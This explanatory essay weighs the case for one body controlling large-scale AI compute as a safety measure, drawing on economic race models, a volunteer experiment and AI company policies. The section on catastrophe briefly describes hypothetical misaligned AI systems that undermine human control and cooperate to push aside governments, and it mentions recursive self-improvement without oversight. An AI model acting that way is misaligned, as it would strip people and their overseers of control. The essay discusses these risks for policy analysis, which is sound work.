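# AI monopoly as a safety measure: the arguments for and against a single controller of large-scale compute

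## What would it mean for one body to control large-scale AI?

An AI monopoly would give one body, such as a company, a government project or an international organisation, sole authority over the largest AI computing processes. Supporters are mostly motivated by fear that developers racing towards very powerful AI will cut corners, and that one developer's mistake could harm everybody. A controller with no competitors could take its time. Critics answer that sole control of such a technology would itself be a disaster. The essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026) takes this position.

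### What compute is and what it does

"Compute" means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. It also means the amount of calculation involved, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The other technical inputs to AI are data and algorithms, and combining them all takes skilled people.

If one body can control advanced AI at all, it will most likely do so through compute, because compute is physical. Anyone can copy a data set, code or a finished model and send it abroad in minutes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips are easier to control. A data centre with thousands of specialised chips draws so much power that it is hard to hide. Suppliers can refuse to deliver the chips, inspectors can count them, and a handful of companies dominate several steps in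 making them.

Developers use compute for two jobs, one of which is training. They run enormous amounts of data through a neural network and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it performs well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer describes two stages of training for current language models (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining teaches the model to predict text, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Sastry and colleagues found that the compute used in notable training runs had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

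The other job is running the finished model, called inference. Answering one question takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, but popular models answer so many that inference uses most of the world's AI compute. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. A body that controlled the largest training runs would decide which new models are made, and if it also controlled large-scale inference, it would decide who may use existing ones.

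### The frontier at the end of 2026

A frontier developer is an organisation that builds AI systems at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. In December 2026, three American companies clearly qualify: Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in June that all three had stayed within a few months of each other in capability for a couple of years (Cotra 2026, *Could a company overpower nations?*).

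The gap between the two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, is smaller still. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter issue *AI*, put their best public models level in late November, at about 174 on a capability index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. One generation of models earlier, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164, as Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI measured a rise in the top score of 14 points a year from September 2024 to the summer of 2026, and at that pace a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. The top score rose faster between June and November 2026, from 162 to 174, or roughly 25 points a year, which would shrink the same lead to a month.

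Which company leads also depends on the test. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index that Fable 5.2 led. A week earlier, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but judged it bad at software engineering.

Other developers are months behind the leading companies. Raschka measured how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, lag behind the first closed model to reach the same score. The lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. These figures compare only public releases. Raschka points out that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so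 the true lag could be greater.

None of these systems is yet artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches people across the full range of intellectual work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. The companies are nonetheless competing to reach AGI first, and Parekh counts about $895 billion in compute commitments at Anthropic and $750 billion at OpenAI.

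In this debate, a race is a contest in which each developer gains by arriving before its rivals and so has a reason to take less care in order to move faster. The companies avoid the word in public, but the technology columnist M.G. Siegler used it in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), writing, "It's a race. To AGI." He wrote this in August, when the frontier seemed to have gone quiet for a few weeks, and compared the lull to the yellow flag in motor racing, under which drivers slow down and may not overtake. The developers had made no formal agreement to hold back in this way.

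### The catastrophe that people fear

Sastry and colleagues list several extreme risks from AI, including mass surveillance, biological weapons and threats to international stability. The case for a monopoly depends mostly on another risk they list, misalignment. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers did not intend. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but in one much more capable than people, it could end with humans losing control of their own affairs or dying out. "Catastrophe" here means a disaster on that scale, one that harms everyone, including whoever caused it.

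In a scenario Cotra describes, every country's armed forces come to depend on AI because only AI can defend against other countries' AI. Developers train all these systems in broadly similar ways, and the training may reward undermining human control. If the systems that run the American and Chinese militaries are both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to push aside both governments, even without sharing a goal.

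Much of the worry concerns speed. AI already helps with AI research, and at some point AI systems might improve their successors with little human help, which is called recursive self-improvement. Kaplan writes that developers "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" because alignment is still so uncertain. A three-month lead today gives a company a slightly better product, but in Cotra's account, the same lead at the start of recursive self-improvement could soon give it systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's. That prospect gives each developer a strong reason to hurry when hurrying would be most dangerous.

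### The argument for a monopoly, in four premises

The case for a single controller rests on four claims:

1. Rivalry makes developers take risks that they would otherwise avoid.
2. A body without rivals would use its freedom to be careful.
3. One body can attain control of the largest computing processes, and that control is enough to exclude rivals.
4. The dangers of sole control are smaller than the dangers it removes.

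All four claims have to be true. If developers are reckless for some other reason, such as not believing in the danger, removing their rivals won't make them careful. A controller with plenty of time might also use it to pursue profit or politics instead of safety. Controlling the big data centres would achieve little if a rival could reach the same capability with a small one, which becomes easier as algorithmic efficiency (the capability a given amount of compute yields) improves. And a monopoly that did prevent an AI catastrophe could still be a bad choice if it led to a dictatorship.

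An argument that needs all four claims to be true is weaker than any one of them. Someone who gives each claim a 70% chance and treats them as independent should give the whole argument only a 24% chance. But the claims are not independent. The last is a comparison, so every doubt about the first two makes it harder to satisfy. If ending rivalry would make developers only a little more careful, even a modest danger from sole control is enough to outweigh that benefit.

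Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the best-known analysis of such a merger, tentatively concludes that centralisation, meaning fewer independent frontier developers, is "probably net bad", chiefly because it would concentrate power. The note accepts that several projects have incentives to move fast, perhaps fast enough to neglect safety, but it also lists ways competition can help. Rivals inspect each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Teams inside a single project might also race each other.

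Cotra argues that keeping several companies evenly matched would stop any of them from gaining unaccountable power, but that a tighter race would leave each company less room for safety work. People who disagree about monopoly often agree on both points and differ over which danger is larger.

### Who controls, what they control, and how far it reaches

"One body controls AI" can describe very different worlds, and an objection to one may not touch another.

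The controller could be a company, a state or an international body. A company might gain control by buying or outspending its competitors, or by winning the race outright, as in Cotra's scenario. DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, had a gentler version of this in an early plan for one team to build AGI. A state might merge its domestic developers into a national project. An international body could resemble MAGIC, a proposed multinational consortium that would do all the most advanced AI work. Each might go wrong in different ways, because a company answers to shareholders and courts, a state project to a government, and an international body to its member states.

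The body's control could be narrow or broad. Under the narrow version, only the body could carry out training runs that exceed a compute threshold, a preset amount of calculation. Other firms could still train smaller models and run as many copies of existing ones as they liked. Under the broad version, the body would control all large-scale computing for AI, including inference. That would close more loopholes, but it would also let one organisation decide which hospitals, newspapers or opposition parties can use advanced AI, a far greater power than deciding what to train next.

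Reach is the element people most easily overlook. Suppose the US government merged Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI laboratory into one project and forbade anyone else in the country to train large models. That would be a monopoly inside the United States, and the three companies would no longer race each other. But Moonshot would still be in China, about three months behind on Raschka's measure, and Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be on computers all over the world, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. There would be fewer rivals, and the most important one left would be a foreign power. It is unclear whether that rivalry would then ease or sharpen. Forethought's note points out that pooling American compute might lengthen the lead and so allow more time for caution, but also that China might respond by pooling its own.

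An alliance of countries falls between a national monopoly and a worldwide one. It shuts out more potential rivals than one country can, but it needs more governments to agree. Only a worldwide monopoly would remove rivalry completely, so anything smaller would bring at most part of the benefit. The four premises, in their strictest form, describe a worldwide monopoly.

### Regulators, cartels and singletons

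A regulator sets limits for many firms and builds nothing itself. The US government's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was a mild example. It required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Siegler mentions two stronger ideas from the summer of 2026, a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release and a proposal by DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for an industry-wide standards body. Under any of these, firms still compete within the limits. But Sastry and colleagues report the objection that licences for large amounts of compute could raise barriers to competition and centralise power. A regulator that granted only one licence would have created a monopoly.

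A cartel is a group of separate firms that agree to limit competition among themselves. In an AI cartel, each firm would keep its own chips, staff and models, so any of them could leave. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt "common limits" on capability and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. Kaplan, at Anthropic, welcomed the idea of shared measures. Such rules have the structure of a cartel, but their purpose is safety rather than higher prices. They are meant to reduce the pressure to rush, as a monopoly would, while keeping several developers.

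The third term, "singleton", comes from philosophy. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The concept is deliberately abstract. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would count, and a self-enforcing moral code that everyone adopted might too. World government in the ordinary sense is one type. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom's first example of such a problem is a dangerous arms race.

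An AI monopoly and a singleton can each exist without the other. A company with sole rights to large training runs in one country would still pay taxes, obey courts and face foreign armies, while a world republic could allow a hundred AI companies and police them all. But an AI monopoly could become a singleton. Bostrom expected that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could stop everyone else from catching up. A worldwide compute monopoly would start with much of that lead and with legal authority to keep it.

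## Why would rival developers take risks that a single developer would not?

The usual argument for the first premise, that rivalry makes developers take risks, is that precautions take time and the delay can put a developer behind its rivals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. A government may also hesitate to slow its own industry if it thinks other countries are not taking similar precautions.

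A catastrophe also harms whoever causes it, so even a selfish developer has a reason to be careful. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how much a developer gains by arriving first and how likely its own project is to cause the catastrophe. Since 2013 researchers have built mathematical models to work this out. The models can show what has to be true for rivalry to be dangerous, and roughly how much danger a single developer would remove, but they cannot prove that real companies behave as the models assume.

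### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that much of the later work builds on. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk because the losers never finish.

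The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest. If µ is 10, it helps only a tenth as much.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. Despite the name, enmity need not involve hatred. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, reuse the model for commercial firms and suggest that e could be low because finishing first brings little advantage.

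Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The easiest version to solve is the one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se, and the expected gain is εse/µ.
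- If it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

The team keeps cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(en). If that comes to more than 1, every team is completely safe. Otherwise, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Lowering e to 0.5 removes the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60% for five.

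Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team risks less by skimping on safety but gains just as much. One team among five will probably lose the race, so its AI will probably not be the one that goes wrong, and it has less reason to worry about its own precautions.

Cutting corners gives no team an advantage, because they all cut by the same amount and each still has a 1/n chance of winning. With five teams and e = 1, each has a one-in-five chance of winning and the winner has a one-in-five chance of avoiding disaster, so a team's expected payoff is 0.04. If all five took full precautions, it would be 0.2, five times as high, but any team that was careful on its own would lose.

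A lone team is certain to win, so cutting safety gains it nothing and makes its own AI more dangerous. It therefore chooses s = 1, and the risk is zero. Putting n = 1 into the formula gives the wrong answer, because the step in which the chance of winning rises by ε/µ assumes there is a rival to overtake. Rivalry causes all of the danger in this model, partly because the model assumes that speed has no value except for beating someone else.

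### What the teams know about each other

The risk also depends on what the teams know about capabilities. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams take more risks than strong ones. A team of capability x chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five, compared with 50% and 80% when teams don't know any capabilities, including their own.

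If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest always wins. With a lead of Δ over the second team, it can maintain a safety level of s = Δ/e before the runner-up has a reason to cut its own precautions to overtake it. A team with a large lead can be completely safe, while a team that is barely ahead has to drop almost all its precautions. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the average risk is again 67% and 83%. AI companies today publish models and test results, so they are closer to this version than to the one in which nobody knows anything. The two leaders are only weeks apart, and in the model such a narrow lead leaves little room for precautions.

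Adding teams can reduce the danger. Suppose teams know only their own capability, skill matters a lot (µ = 5) and enmity is moderate (e = 0.5). When µ is this large, the risk with n teams is (en − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)µⁿ). That is 1.5²/(3 × 5²), or 3%, for two teams and 3⁵/(6 × 5⁵), or about 1.3%, for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win.

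The exception is narrow. With the same values of µ and e but full knowledge of each other's capability, two teams run a risk of about 10% and five run about 22%. A lone team is still the safest. But anyone merging five developers into two would need to know which kind of race they were in, because the merger could more than double the risk.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is the most useful way to reduce their number. They also recommend lowering enmity, for example by building trust or sharing discoveries. The windfall clause that Bova and colleagues study, a promise to give away much of the profit from winning, also lowers enmity because less depends on who wins.

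### Putting numbers on the race

Developers have reasons to hurry even without rivals, because profits that arrive sooner are worth more. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to separate those reasons from the ones that rivalry adds. Gan models the period between the first AI that automates machine learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to use for making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

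A catastrophe at any developer wipes out the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, every developer keeps its ordinary business, and one also becomes the commercial leader. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of becoming the leader but doesn't guarantee it. With Gan's numbers, a developer a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other becomes the leader 55% of the time.

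Going slower helps because it gives safety researchers more time to learn before models become very dangerous. In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. If researchers learned nothing in the extra time, a delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and neither competing nor cooperating developers would choose to slow down. A patient monopolist is therefore safer only if someone uses the time to make AI safer.

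#### The hurdle for one more month

The main result is a condition for accepting delay. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rates at which a catastrophe might occur. (When the total is small, it is close to the ordinary probability, so a hazard of 0.12 means a probability of about 11%.) A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if a month is worth a hazard reduction of at least

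Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

The formula comes from comparing what one developer gains and loses by waiting. Let V be the hazard reduction if every developer waits a month. One developer is responsible for only 1/N of the industry's hazard, so by waiting alone it reduces the total by V/N. It loses r because its profits arrive a month later, and κ(N − 1)π/N because its chance of the prize falls. Waiting is worthwhile if V/N is larger than the sum of these losses. Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle.

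With three developers the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, and it has these parts:

- Discounting contributes 0.25%. Any developer that prefers money now to money later has this reason to hurry, with or without rivals.
- The hazard externality contributes 0.5%. This is the part of the danger created by one developer's speed that falls on others and so does not enter its own calculation. Each developer's speed endangers three businesses, and it owns only one of them.
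- The contest for the prize contributes 7.5%. Someone will win the prize however fast the industry moves, so a lead helps one developer exactly as much as it hurts the rest.

Gan compares this with a common rule, a limit that binds every developer at once but leaves them separate. The rule sets the research share that is best for the developers as a group. The group gains nothing when one member gets ahead of another, and it counts the damage to all its members, so only discounting still contributes to the hurdle. The hurdle drops to 0.25%, about one thirty-third of the racing hurdle.

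| Situation | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers racing | 10.6 | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers, speed does not affect the prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
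| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Five developers do the same as four, since they too have reached the maximum.

When N = 1, the contest term in the hurdle disappears because N − 1 is zero, and Nr becomes r. A lone developer therefore faces the same 0.25% hurdle as an industry under a common rule, and has the same 6% risk. This supports the first premise, because in the model a developer without rivals takes less risk. It also means that a monopoly is no safer than a common rule that everyone obeys.

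That tie depends on how Gan counts the danger. In the main version, the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many developers there are. In another version, each developer adds a fixed amount to the hazard. The formulas then give a lone developer a small advantage, with a risk of about 4% compared with 6% for three developers under a common rule.

#### How far to trust the numbers

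The table's 75% figure for three racing developers is an assumption. Gan took it, the 18-month period and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and chose κ so that three of them would do so in the model. Other assumptions include a prize worth half the industry's value and a discount rate of 3% a year. From these assumptions, the model estimates how the risk changes when the number of developers or the rules change. Gan calls the scenario illustrative.

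Ending the race brings a smaller benefit if full-speed development is less dangerous. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, an improvement of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main scenario. The racing hurdle also falls, to 1.7% a month, which is about seven times the hurdle under the common rule.

The prize also matters less in the 25% scenario. Gan measured its importance by removing the contest for the prize and the hazard externality one at a time. The result depends on the order, because each makes the other worse. In the 75% scenario, the contest accounts for 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, and 39% if it is removed second. In the 25% scenario, the figures are 69% and 20%. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, developers would spend at least half their compute on capability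 research even with no prize to win. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median risk estimates of 5 to 10%, though they do not ask specifically about a rapid takeoff.

Time matters as much as the number of developers. The 6% figure requires developers to use less than a thousandth of their compute for capability research for 69 months, almost six years. When Gan allowed the common rule to delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the best result was 47%. A monopoly in one country might face a similar limit if a foreign competitor were a year behind.

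Better safety research doesn't solve the problem either, because racing developers use part of the improvement to go faster. In one of Gan's tests, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the three developers kept the same speed. Because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66%.

### Racing for a prize that is not worth having

In Gan's model, each developer has its own compute, and adding another developer takes nothing from the rest. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, consider the case where resources are scarce. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the chance that its AGI causes doom. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to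 cause doom.

They also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the firms race for it anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, quotes Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe that another firm caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

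As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two firms are racing to build AGI. It has a 50% chance of going well, in which case the winner gains 6, and a 50% chance of catastrophe, in which case both firms lose 10. Building it is worth 3 − 5 = −2 to a firm that is sure to win. A firm that quits while its rival carries on still faces the catastrophe risk, so it can expect −5. If it stays in and has an even chance of winning, it can expect 1.5 − 5 = −3.5, which is better than quitting. If nobody built AGI, both firms would get 0. A single firm can choose not to build, or wait until the odds improve, but two rivals can't reach that outcome unless each trusts the other to stop.

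*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also describes a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. It argues that they do this because the firm that comes second has no chance of safely controlling AGI, and even a small chance is better than none. It also finds that well-designed legal liability could discourage unsafe deployment.

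Competitive pressure helps to explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending enormous sums on it. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that some firms may want industry-wide rules because these would relieve the pressure to keep up. On this account, company heads can mean their warnings and still sincerely believe that stopping alone would be pointless.

#### When more resources make firms safer

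Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources lower the risk of doom when the number of firms is below the critical level and raise it when the number is above. According to UChicago Harris, firms with few competitors can use the extra resources for safety as well as capability.

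Impatience probably explains why the effect reverses. Firms that expect to benefit from AGI want it soon, which pushes them to neglect safety. More resources shorten the wait, so impatience matters less and they can take more care. Firms that expect AGI to be bad for them on balance would prefer it later, which restrains them a little. More resources shorten their wait too, and so weaken their only restraint.

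So a limit on compute could backfire in an industry with only a few firms. Dziuda suggests first limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capability.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, which lends some support to centralisation. They find the same for a cautious public project that enters the race, even though it would add a developer. UChicago Harris reports that such a project could provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. If that is right, safety depends on how cautious the developers are as well as how many there are, and a government could make the race safer without taking it over.

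### Two rivals may be the worst number

One of the three had earlier published a model in which extra competitors reduce the danger. In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on a risky technology. A catastrophe occurs if the player who loosens them most crosses an unknown threshold. Otherwise, the players compete for a prize, and those with looser restrictions have a stronger technology and a better chance of winning.

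Suppose each player values the prize at only a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. If a technical advantage helps moderately in the competition, Polborn's formula gives a catastrophe risk of 6.7% with two players, 6.1% with three and 4.5% with five. If the advantage is ten times as decisive, the figures are 42%, 39% and 32%. In both cases the risk is highest with two players. These figures assume that the players settle on the safest stable outcome, but the outcome in which they all drop every restriction is also stable.

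A single developer would again be safest, because it wins the prize whatever it does and has no reason to relax its precautions. But the models disagree about whether risk falls as the number of developers shrinks toward one. Going from three developers to two lowers the risk from 75% to 53% in Gan's model, but raises it from 39% to 42% in the more competitive version of Polborn's.

Gan and Polborn disagree because they make different assumptions about how danger adds up. Gan treats each developer as a separate source of danger, so one of three developers that speeds up adds only a third of the danger it would add alone. The more developers there are, the less each one's speed seems to matter, and the more recklessly each behaves. In Polborn's model, the danger depends only on the loosest restrictions. A developer that goes further than the others adds the full extra danger however many competitors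 it has, and with many competitors, that extra step is less likely to win it the prize.

Whether Gan's or Polborn's model is closer to reality depends on the kind of catastrophe. If each laboratory might independently cause an accident, such as losing control of a model during training, then more laboratories mean more chances for one, as Gan assumes. Polborn's model fits better if the technology itself becomes dangerous above some level of capability, no matter who develops it. AI might well involve both kinds of danger, so partial centralisation would not necessarily provide part of the benefit of a monopoly. Two national projects, one American and one Chinese, would be an improvement on today's industry in Gan's model but possibly the worst case in Polborn's.

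Polborn also finds that the most reckless player determines the danger for everyone. When Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, heard that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the ocean, he first thought it would be better to live under the Nazis than take any chance of ending humanity. In the model, a player with that attitude does not reduce the danger if another player wants the prize badly enough. This weakens the reassuring part of the result, because Polborn's figures hold the attitude of the most reckless player fixed, but in practice each newcomer might be more reckless than anyone before.

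Competition can also make firms too slow to release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI system now or test it first and release it later. If arriving first brings a large advantage, both may release too early. But if their systems are similar and private testing is unreliable, each firm can learn more by watching what happens to the other's system. Both may then wait for the other to go first, even though releasing immediately would raise their combined profits. This result applies to harms that firms can survive and learn from, not to a mistake that ends the world, because an unsafe product in the model causes damage for one period and its maker then withdraws it.

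### What a lone developer would still get wrong

Removing rivals eliminates only the haste that rivals cause. In Gan's model, a lone developer still discounts the future, and its caution depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3% a year, it accepts a 6% risk of catastrophe. At 9% a year, or 0.75% a month, its hurdle would equal that of three developers with no contest between them, and it would accept a 12% risk, as the table shows. At 33% a year, it would accept a risk of about 33%. A company under pressure from investors, or a government that wanted results before an election, could be that impatient even without a competitor.

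A lone developer also counts only its own losses. Having a single developer removes the hazard externality between developers, but most of the people whom a catastrophe would harm don't own an AI company. Gan's 6% is the level of risk that is best for the developers, and it leaves out what everyone else would lose. The general problem does not require a competitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a market failure, in which the cost of developing a product is less than its total cost to society, and notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

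Choi and colleagues model a monopolist that can release a system at once or spend a period testing it. Suppose the firm's legal liability for an unsafe system would be twice its profit from a safe one, while the total harm to society would be twenty times that profit. Suppose also that customers gain as much from a safe system as the firm earns, that testing catches 80% of unsafe systems, and that the second period matters as much as the first. Under their formulas, the firm skips testing if it thinks the chance of an unsafe system is below 38%, but testing is worth the wait for society once that chance exceeds 11%. Between those two figures, the monopolist releases its system too early even though it has no rivals.

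The monopolist can also wait longer than society would like, if customers would gain far more than the firm could charge them and its liability covered most of the possible harm. Choi and colleagues calculate the level of liability that would make its choice match society's. No court would be left to enforce that liability after an extinction-level catastrophe, so a law would have to make careless developers pay beforehand.

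The models also assume that developers know the correct odds of a catastrophe. Under Gan's formula, a lone developer that believed the danger to be a third of its true size would accept a 12% risk while thinking it was being prudent. If it believed the danger to be an eleventh of its true size, it would accept about 33%. Racing developers can make the same mistake while also facing pressure to win, but a monopoly leaves everyone dependent on one organisation's estimate.

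Finally, none of the models describes what a winner might do with its power, except through the single number that Armstrong and colleagues call enmity (e). In their race between five teams with e = 1, the risk of disaster is 80% and each team's expected payoff is 0.04. If one team took over and excluded the other four, the risk would fall to zero. But the other four consider its success as bad as a disaster, so their payoff would also fall to zero, and each of them would rather race. With e = 0.5, each team's expected payoff is 0.24 from racing and 0.5 from living under another team's monopoly, so all four would accept the monopoly. A monopoly therefore removes the most danger when rivals most fear each other's victory, but those rivals are also the least likely to agree to one unless they have a share in it.

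## Does the evidence show that organisations without rivals are more careful?

The race models assume that developers weigh risk against speed and choose whatever suits them best. Real organisations also have deadlines, habits and bosses, so the first two premises (that rivalry causes risk-taking, and that a body without rivals would be careful) need evidence about how people behave. Nobody has had a monopoly on advanced AI, so there is no direct test. The closest evidence comes from an experiment with paid volunteers, the written policies of AI companies, and industries where some organisations faced more competition than others.

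### A race between paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round from then on had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

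Each Unsafe choice raised the winner's chance of losing all their earnings. In pairs with a maximum risk of 90%, a winner who chose Unsafe in every round had a 90% chance of losing everything, and one who chose it in a third of the rounds had a 30% chance. Other pairs played with a maximum of 60% or 10%. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 choices.

The rules strongly reward a single unsafe move. In a nine-round game, which is the expected length, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and has only a 10% chance of losing it, even when the maximum risk is 90%. That player's expected payoff is 99 units. But if both players choose Unsafe in every round, they tie again and face the maximum risk. The table shows the expected payoffs for a nine-round game and what the participants did from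 the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Payoff if both always play Safe | Payoff if both always play Unsafe | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: people would play Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and their appetite for gambling would help predict their choices. Neither prediction held, as people played Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how they played the race. The researchers added the 10% version later, and its higher rate of Unsafe play only just passes the usual test of statistical significance.

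The researchers then looked for other patterns, which can suggest ideas but only weakly confirm them. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the main analysis, players who had just played Safe had nearly double the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just played Unsafe. In the analysis planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless from the start, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the larger figure may therefore come from reckless pairs rather than from players responding to each other's moves.

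The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead, but this result was significant in only one of two versions of the main analysis. There was no such pattern among players who had just chosen Unsafe. In a simpler analysis, the player who was ahead was, if anything, more reckless.

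The experiment also can't show how much rivalry contributed to the unsafe play, because nobody played alone. A version with one player and a guaranteed prize would test the first premise directly, and it would be cheap to run. In addition, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. People may behave differently when they gamble with other people's lives instead of £2 of their own.

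### What AI companies have written about their rivals

Company policies come from the people who make the real decisions, but these policies also deserve some suspicion, because a company that wants to move faster can always blame its competitors.

When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes this promise and the February 2026 rewrite that replaced it. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the edition that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them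 unilaterally".

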